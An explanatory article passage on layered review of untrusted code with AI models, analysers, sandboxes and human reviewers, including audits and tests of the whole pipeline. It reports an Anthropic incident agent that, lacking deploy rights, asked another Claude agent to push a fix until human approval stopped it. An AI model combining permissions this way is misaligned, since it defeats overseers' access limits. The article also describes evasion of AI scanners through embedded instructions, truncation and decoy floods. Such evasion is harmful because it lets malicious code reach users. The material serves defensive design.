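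A model receives the stored characters rather than their on-screen appearance, so it doesn't necessarily make the same mistake as a human reviewer. But hidden characters can cause problems for models too. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) examines how GPT models handle four kinds of change that a person can't see, including reordered text and letters replaced by identical-looking ones.

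### The reviewer's queue

Even a good reviewer has limited time. Suppose a model checks 10,000 files, of which 10 are malicious. It detects 90% of the malicious files and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If a person reviews every flagged file, the queue contains

N[πd + (1 − π)a] = 10,000 × (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 509 files,

where N is the number of files, π the share that are malicious, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate. Nine of the 509 are malicious. At 15 minutes each, the queue takes about 127 hours, which is more than three weeks of full-time work for one person. The tenth malicious file isn't in the queue at all.

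Almost all of this work comes from false alarms:

| False alarm rate | Files in the queue | Malicious files among them | Hours at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 509 | 9 | 127 |
| 1% | 109 | 9 | 27 |
| 0.1% | 19 | 9 | 5 |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one file, so a team with too much to review saves far more time by lowering the false alarm rate. The team has to make sure the change doesn't also lower the detection rate.

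Reviewing a file may take longer than fifteen minutes. The developers in the study by Tufano and colleagues spent over 50 hours on 72 reviews, an average of at least 42 minutes each, and the programs they reviewed were short. At that rate, the queue of 509 files would take about 356 hours. The experts in the study by Basque and colleagues needed more than an hour per program and still missed many of the points on the scoring sheet.

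The reviewer will also miss some of the nine. In the experiment with the weak algorithm, 61% of the people told to look for security problems found it. If the reviewer recognises the same share of malicious files, the model and the reviewer together stop between five and six of the original ten. This is only an illustration, because the experiment involved ordinary flaws. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the reviewer's work, since someone who dismissed the entire queue without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

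The maintainers of the data-transfer tool curl have faced a queue like this. From 2019 they offered rewards for reports of security flaws, and they confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg writes that more than 15% of reports used to be correct. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as the project received a flood of machine-written reports and the quality of the others declined. Some false reports took a long time to disprove, and Stenberg describes a serious mental toll. The rewards ended on 31 January 2026.

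Only 1.8% of the queue in the calculation above is malicious, so its reviewer would have to reject even more false alarms for each real find than curl's maintainers did. The comparison isn't exact, because the reviewer of a flagged file doesn't have to argue with a reporter, and Stenberg writes that some of curl's reporters went to great lengths to defend their findings. Curl also isn't typical, since other open-source projects that pay rewards, including Ruby and Node, saw no comparable rise in reports.

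The curl project tried several other measures first, as Stenberg explained in a talk covered by LWN, a news site for open-source developers. A form asking reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Rejecting all AI-assisted reports would have meant losing real findings. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes an interview in which Stenberg said he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

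### Reading the code before the verdict

Reviewers can avoid anchoring on the model's verdict by reading the code and writing down their own verdict first. The team can then investigate any disagreement, and any agreement is stronger evidence than a reviewer's approval of the model's summary.

Results from reverse engineering seem to favour asking the model first. Nine of the ten participants with the best understanding rates put all their questions to the model on their first visit to a function. But they may have been better analysts who didn't need to come back, and nobody had planted anything to mislead the model. Asking first may be faster for code written in good faith, while reading first is safer when the author may be an attacker. No controlled experiment seems to have compared the two approaches on manipulated code.

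To hide the verdict, the team also has to mix in some files that the model passed as safe, because a reviewer who receives only flagged files knows the verdict before opening them. Reviewing 100 of these would take another 25 hours in the example, but it would also let the team check for problems the model missed.

Tools can help a little with bias and tiredness. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) designed prototypes to counter confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and the decline in judgement after many decisions. Developers responded well to some of them. But the study tested usability, and a tool developers like doesn't necessarily help them find more flaws.

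### Asking for evidence that can be rerun

A team can require every alarm to come with something a script can run, such as a witness input. This moves work from the reviewer to the person or model that raised the alarm. The three people who reported a buffer overflow that didn't exist had no way to run the program. If the model had had to supply an input that crashed the program, the claim would have failed before anyone spent time on it.

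Curl's experience supports this. Stenberg writes that proposed code changes have been much less of a problem than security reports, because about 200 automated jobs check each change before a person needs to look at it. Security reports are mostly prose, so a person has to read them.

A strict requirement to reproduce every reported flaw would reject some correct reports, such as one describing a race condition that shows up once in a thousand runs. A team can make exceptions for such reports, but should then expect a longer queue. The requirement also doesn't help with a file that the model has passed as safe, because there is no reported flaw to reproduce.

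### Random audits of files passed as safe

A reviewer who sees only flagged files can find the model's false alarms but not its misses. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) makes a similar point about AI code review, where a system can look more precise just by dropping more of its findings. A person can find some of the misses by auditing a random sample of the files that passed.

Random audits are almost useless for finding a single malicious file that earlier checks missed. In the example, about 9,490 files passed and one of them is malicious. A random audit of 100 files has roughly a 1% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to examine about 9,000 files, which would take about 2,250 hours.

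They work much better against a widespread failure. Suppose a new kind of deceptive comment gets malicious files past the model until they make up 2% of those it passes. A random sample of 100 would then include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The reviewer still has to recognise the file. If they recognise only half of such files, the chance of finding the problem falls to about 63%.

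A clean audit is limited evidence that the passed files are safe. If n audited files are all clean, the rate of malicious files among those passed is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 clean files would suggest a rate below 1%. But this assumes that the reviewer never misses a malicious file and that the files are independent. Files from the same author or campaign may all contain the same trick. Kwon found no errors in 178 claims from an AI reviewer, which by a similar calculation would put the error rate below about 2%, but declined to treat that figure as an upper limit because the conditions for the calculation didn't hold.

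A team can improve its chances of catching manipulation by auditing risky files, such as those that use the network, more often. It should keep part of the sample fully random, since an attacker may know which files look risky.

### Planted test cases

Malicious files are so rare in the review queue that a team can't easily tell whether its reviewers would recognise one. It can find out by planting files whose correct verdict it already knows. Planting them before the model's check tests the model and the reviewer together, while adding them straight to the queue tests only the reviewer.

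Twenty planted files would add five hours to the 127 hours in the example. If the reviewer caught 16 of them, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. Twenty files are therefore enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything, but not to distinguish a good reviewer from an average one.

Comparing two procedures takes more cases than teams may expect. Kwon compared four versions of an AI reviewer on eight cases with planted defects. Two versions would have had to differ on at least six of the eight cases, always in the same direction, to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. Kwon concludes that the design could not have revealed a difference, so the study does not show that there was none.

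The planted files also have to resemble the attacks the team is worried about. A reviewer who catches 20 copies of old malware may still approve a familiar routine with one changed sign, so the set should include altered routines and false comments. Reviewers shouldn't be able to recognise the test files by their names or dates. The team also needs a reliable list of what it planted, so that it can keep any test file a reviewer approves by mistake out of the finished product.

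## Combining the checks

Expert time is scarce, so most teams want automatic checks to handle as many files as possible before a person sees any. As well as ordering the checks by price, the team has to decide in advance which results can block a file, which can release it and which only justify another check.

### Four files and five steps

Suppose a company reviews every package before its programmers can install it. First, a parser reads each file and a script makes a cleaned copy. A language model gives a first interpretation of the cleaned copy. A static analyser then scans the original, and a second model reads the cleaned copy without seeing the first model's answer. If any of these results includes a claim that can be tested by running the code, a fixed script runs it. Any cases still unresolved go to a person.

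One file formats dates. The parser processes the whole file, a search finds no text addressed to an AI, and both models describe the file as a date formatter. The analyser finds no code that opens network connections or starts other programs. The company therefore accepts the file without human review.

Another file, like the GuardBreaker script, contains a request that models decline. This time the request is in a text string, so the cleaning script leaves it in place. The first model refuses to answer, which triggers a sandbox run. There the file downloads and starts an unknown program, and a fixed rule blocks the package.

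The third file contains `read_document`, the function with the faulty folder check. The first model labels it safe, but the analyser reports that text from a web request reaches a file operation. Neither result is proof. A harness then requests a document in the neighbouring folder and the function opens it, which proves the flaw without anyone having to judge whether the model or the analyser is more trustworthy.

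The last file contains a familiar routine with one changed comparison sign. It has no suspicious text, the analyser has no rule about the routine, and both models misidentify it as the standard version, so the company installs it. Running it alongside a reference implementation might have exposed the change, but no earlier result gave the company a reason to do so. A team can reduce this risk by requiring such a comparison for every routine that security depends on, such as a password check, regardless of the models' output.

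### What each result can settle

One result can be enough to block a file but not to release it, because wrongly blocking a file for a while usually does less damage than releasing a harmful one. ESET recommends that no language model have sole authority to declare code safe. The table applies the same principle to the other steps.

| Step | What its result can settle alone | What it can only pass on |
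|---|---|---|
| Parsing and text search | The file breaks a fixed rule, such as a ban on hidden control characters | No suspicious text found |
| First model | Nothing | A verdict and the lines that support it |
| Static analyser and second model | Nothing | Alerts, verdicts and disagreements |
| Execution | A flaw exists, or a model's claim is false | A run with no harmful behaviour |
| Person | Release or rejection, after reading the code | A case they can't resolve, which stays blocked |

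If no single automatic result is enough to release a file, a person has to approve every file unless the team sets a rule for combining results. For example, the rule could allow automatic release if the parser and both models read the whole file, no check raised a concern, and the file contains no code for using the network, starting programs or changing other files. A file that contains any such code would also have to be run. The date formatter meets this rule, but the altered routine might meet it too.

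### When to escalate a file

Disagreement between checks is the most common reason to escalate, but it's a weak sign of an attack, since models often disagree about ordinary code. The next step should be to run the code or ask the analyser a narrower question. The file should go to a person only if that doesn't resolve the disagreement.

If a model has read only part of a file, the file should be escalated, even if that part looked harmless. Schneier on Security describes scanners that send only the beginning of a file to a model, so an attacker can put harmful code further down. ESET warns that unusual or awkwardly structured files may be truncated or only partly parsed, and that attackers could disguise harmful code as confidential data. A script can catch the simplest of these failures by comparing the file's length with the length of the text the model received.

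Splitting a large file into pieces lets the model read all of it, but the model may not connect steps that fall in different pieces. Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026) points out that two steps that run one after another can be far apart in a program's file. Some programs also exceed 40 GB, and malware authors enlarge files on purpose. A team should record that the model read the file in pieces and require a run of the program before releasing it.

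Text addressed to a model is a reason to escalate, whether or not the model obeyed it. Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, advises security teams to treat commands to analysis systems as suspicious when they appear in compiled programs. Searching source code for such commands also finds legitimate ones, because many projects now include instruction files for coding assistants. Anthropic keeps its secure-coding guidelines in such files, according to its deputy security chief, Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. A team can exempt exact copies of instruction files it has approved, but exempting every file with the usual name would let attackers put their text in a file with that name.

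The last trigger is a verdict that depends on something the code doesn't show. If a model calls a function safe because "the caller has already checked the input", the process should find the caller or treat the claim as unconfirmed. To make this practical, the team can require the model to cite a line for each reason, and a script can check that the line exists and isn't a comment. This catches invented evidence and reliance on false comments, but it doesn't catch a model that misreads a familiar routine, because the lines it cites are real.

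Attackers can also exploit escalation. ESET warns that they could steer AI agents towards actions that need human review and take advantage of the delay. Somebody could also submit a thousand harmless files with suspicious comments and hide one real attack among them. If each flagged file first goes to another automatic check, handling them takes mostly computing time. The files should stay blocked in the meantime, so some honest authors will have to wait.

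### Refusals and empty answers

A model's refusal to check code is no evidence that the code is safe, but badly designed software can record it as a clean result. Many scanners return a list of problems, and an empty list may mean that the model read the file and found nothing, or that it refused, ran out of time or answered in a format the software couldn't read.

Each reading therefore needs a status as well as a list of findings. "Completed, no findings" can count towards releasing a file, while "refused" and "failed" can't. ESET advises companies to run further checks when there is no output, and to know what their tools do when a model refuses or can't finish. Cisco Talos gives similar advice in its newsletter. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, writes that refusals can slow or halt an investigation and should go to a person, although this takes time that an attacker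 can use.

A refusal doesn't prove that a file is malicious either. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes how Hugging Face's main cloud model refused to analyse forensic data during a breach in July 2026, which delayed the company's response. Bianco reports that when Talos tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting for security work, higher settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers. A team that treated every refusal as a sign of an attack would block some harmless files.

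Before involving a person, the process can try a model from another developer and run the file in a sandbox. Bianco also wants security teams to control their models' safety filters and lift particular ones in authorised cases. This should reduce refusals, including those that attackers provoke, but wouldn't make the answers the models do give more accurate. It could also make a hijacked agent more dangerous, so limits on its access would matter more.

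### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose three layers each pass 20% of manipulated files. If their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the files get through all three. But files that get past one layer are often harder than average for the next, so the calculation needs the miss rate of each layer on the files that reach it:

P(all pass) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂).

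Here A₁ means that the first layer passes a manipulated file, and P(A₂ | A₁) is the chance that the second layer passes a file the first has passed. If that chance is 70%, and the third layer passes 50% of the manipulated files that get through the first two, then 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 7% of manipulated files pass all three layers, almost nine times as many as if the layers were independent.

| Of 1,000 manipulated files | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
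|---|---|---|
| Pass the first layer | 200 | 200 |
| Pass the first two | 40 | 140 |
| Pass all three | 8 | 70 |

Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the difference. In the right-hand column, the second layer could still miss 20% of the 1,000 files by passing 140 of the 200 that the first layer missed and 60 of the other 800. The third could also pass 200 of the 1,000. If each of the three layers misses 20%, the share that gets through all of them could be anything from zero to 20%.

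Both columns assume that every file one layer passes goes on to the next. To save money, a team might instead send on only the files that the first layer flags. The 200 of the 1,000 manipulated files that the first layer misses would then go into use without further checks. The later layers can remove false alarms, but they can also add misses. If they wrongly dismiss 10% of the 800 correct alarms, misses rise from 200 to 280.

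A team that can't run every check on every file can still run the parser, the text search and the analyser on all the files. It can reserve sandbox runs and human review for escalated files, files with risky abilities and a random sample of the rest.

### How separate layers fail together

Checks fail together if they depend on the same faulty component. If one parser prepares the text for both models and drops the end of a file, neither model can check the missing code. Running the analyser on the original file helps only if the analyser uses a different parser. The installed file must also be identical to the one the team checked. A script can verify this by comparing the files' cryptographic hashes, short values computed from the contents that almost certainly differ if the files do.

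When the same model writes both the verdict and the test, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Two scans that rely on the same description of the project can also share an error. For example, if the description wrongly lists a function as reachable only by trusted staff, every later step may rate a flaw there as unimportant.

A human reviewer who reads only the model's summary also depends on the model. Telling reviewers to be careful may not help much, since Help Net Security describes research in which teaching people about the risks of AI did not remove automation bias. A process that shows reviewers the code before the summary doesn't rely on their vigilance.

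Agents with separate roles can also combine their permissions. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigated incidents but had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent over Slack to push a code fix. A human approval step stopped the change. Clinton concludes that security teams should limit what agents can access and do, including which other agents they can reach, instead of relying on the agents' instructions.

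### Code-security agents from OpenAI and Anthropic

Several AI developers now sell or use agents that combine some of these checks. *Introducing Aardvark* describes a GPT-5 agent that OpenAI launched in 2025. Aardvark reads the whole project and writes a threat model, a description of what the software has to protect and from whom. It scans each new change for vulnerabilities and tries to trigger any suspected ones in a sandbox. Codex, another OpenAI system, then proposes a repair for a person to review.

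OpenAI claims that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of test projects. It doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities or a false alarm rate, so the figure is hard to compare with others. The sandbox run happens only after the model flags a possible flaw, so it can remove false alarms but can't find flaws the model missed.

In March 2026 Aardvark became Codex Security. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, the steps run in much the same order, users can edit the threat model, and sandbox tests take place "where possible". OpenAI claims that the false alarm rate fell by more than 50% during the trial period, which could mean a fall from 60% to 29% or from 4% to 1.9%.

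OpenAI also reports that Codex Security scanned over 1.2 million changes in 30 days and produced 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. The company presents the low share of critical findings, under 0.1% of changes, as a sign that the tool keeps noise down. But a tool that missed most critical flaws would also report few of them. To judge the tool, readers would need to know how many findings were real and how many flaws it missed.

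Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a similar product. Claude reads the project, traces how data moves through it and reports possible vulnerabilities. It then tries to prove or disprove each finding, and rates how severe the problem is and how confident it is in the finding. A person has to approve any repair. Anthropic says this self-review leads to fewer false alarms but doesn't give a false alarm rate. A model checking its own findings may well repeat its first mistake, and the self-review covers only the problems it has reported. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that a scan with the Claude Code version may take a while and use many tokens.

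Anthropic's internal process uses more varied checks. Clinton writes that Claude produces about 80% of the code the company merges, and that several agents, each with a narrow task, review every proposed change. Static analysers add further findings. People must approve all changes to some parts of the code. Elsewhere, they check a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards risky changes.

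Clinton claims that the narrow agents do not share biases and blind spots. That is doubtful if they all run on Claude, since even models from different companies make many of the same errors. Different tasks and separate contexts probably reduce the overlap without removing it. Clinton also reports that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this isn't a detection rate, because a comment can be wrong. Clinton adds that the current automatic checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, an estimate that comes from the company's own review of those incidents.

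None of these documents gives a miss rate for manipulated code. A tool that works well on a company's own software may be unsuitable for files from strangers. *How to Run a Claude Code Security Review Without Chasing False Positives*, a guide from the software vendor Aident AI, reports that Anthropic describes one of its own tools, an automatic reviewer for GitHub, as not hardened against prompt injection in untrusted contributions.

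### The checks side by side

The right combination depends on which manipulations a team expects and how long it can wait for an answer.

| Check | What it can prove | Manipulation it helps against | Cost | Delay | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and text search | The file contains certain text or hidden characters | Deceptive comments, embedded instructions, planted requests | Very low | Seconds | Misleading names and altered routines remain |
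| Several models | At least one is wrong, if their answers conflict | Any kind that doesn't mislead all of them | One model's price times the number of models | As long as the slowest model | Shared errors |
| Static analyser | A route from untrusted data to a dangerous operation exists under its rules | Deceptive comments and embedded instructions | Low after setup | Short once the project builds | Flaws its rules don't cover |
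| Symbolic execution | A precise claim is true or false for the paths explored | Altered routines, if somebody states the right claim | High | Minutes to hours | Too many paths, missing code |
| Execution check | A behaviour occurs with a given input | Altered routines and false claims, with the right input | Building the program and a harness | Minutes to days | Untested inputs |
| Sandbox | The program did what the record shows | Misleading text, buried code | About $2 a file from commercial services | Minutes | Code that stays inactive |
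| Human review | Little by itself, but it can establish what the code is for | Text that misleads only models | Highest | Minutes to weeks | Anchoring, overlooked flaws |

The cheaper checks in the table mostly deal with misleading text. Detecting altered routines requires a precise claim or the right input, and both take work. In Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), Juraj Janosik, ESET's head of AI, says that some conventional layers may be cheaper, easier to set up and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells such layers, but the table supports his point for anything a fixed search can find.

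The delays vary widely within each row. Help Net Security describes a demonstration in which a group of AI agents spent 46 minutes on one malware sample of modest size with no serious defences. A trained analyst may need hours to weeks to confirm a verdict on a difficult sample. A process with a ten-minute limit therefore has to allow "unresolved" as an answer.

### Testing the whole process

Attackers in a test should target the complete process and revise their files after each result. Fixed examples can make a defence look far stronger than it is, as they did in the *ALIBI* study of code comments. An attempt should count as a success only if the process releases the file and the file still does its harm. Testers should also report how many attempts each attacker had and whether the attackers saw the models' explanations or only the final decision.

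The same test has to include ordinary files, because a process that blocks everything has no misses. Besides misses and false alarms, a team should report the share of files left unresolved and how long those files waited. Otherwise it could make its process look accurate by sending every difficult case to a person and leaving those cases out of the count.

Testers should run every layer on every file, including files that another layer has already blocked, because a layer can have a high detection rate and still add little. In the example with overlapping errors, the second layer on its own catches 800 of the 1,000 manipulated files, but only 60 of those got past the first layer. With independent errors, 160 of them would have.

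Testers can also switch off one layer at a time and let the attackers adapt again. A text search, for example, may catch almost nothing because attackers who know about it avoid obvious commands. Testers can see its value only when they switch it off and attackers can use those commands again.

A hundred manipulated files would usually be enough to tell a 7% miss rate from a 0.8% one, since the expected number of misses is seven at the higher rate and about one at the lower. The files have to contain different attacks, because repeating one attack a hundred times is closer to running a single test.

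Clinton writes that when Anthropic introduces a new AI reviewer, humans approve its comments until it has earned trust, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. Clinton doesn't say how often those attempts succeed. The tests need to be repeated after every model update, using recent attacks, since a model may detect last year's malware only because it memorised it.
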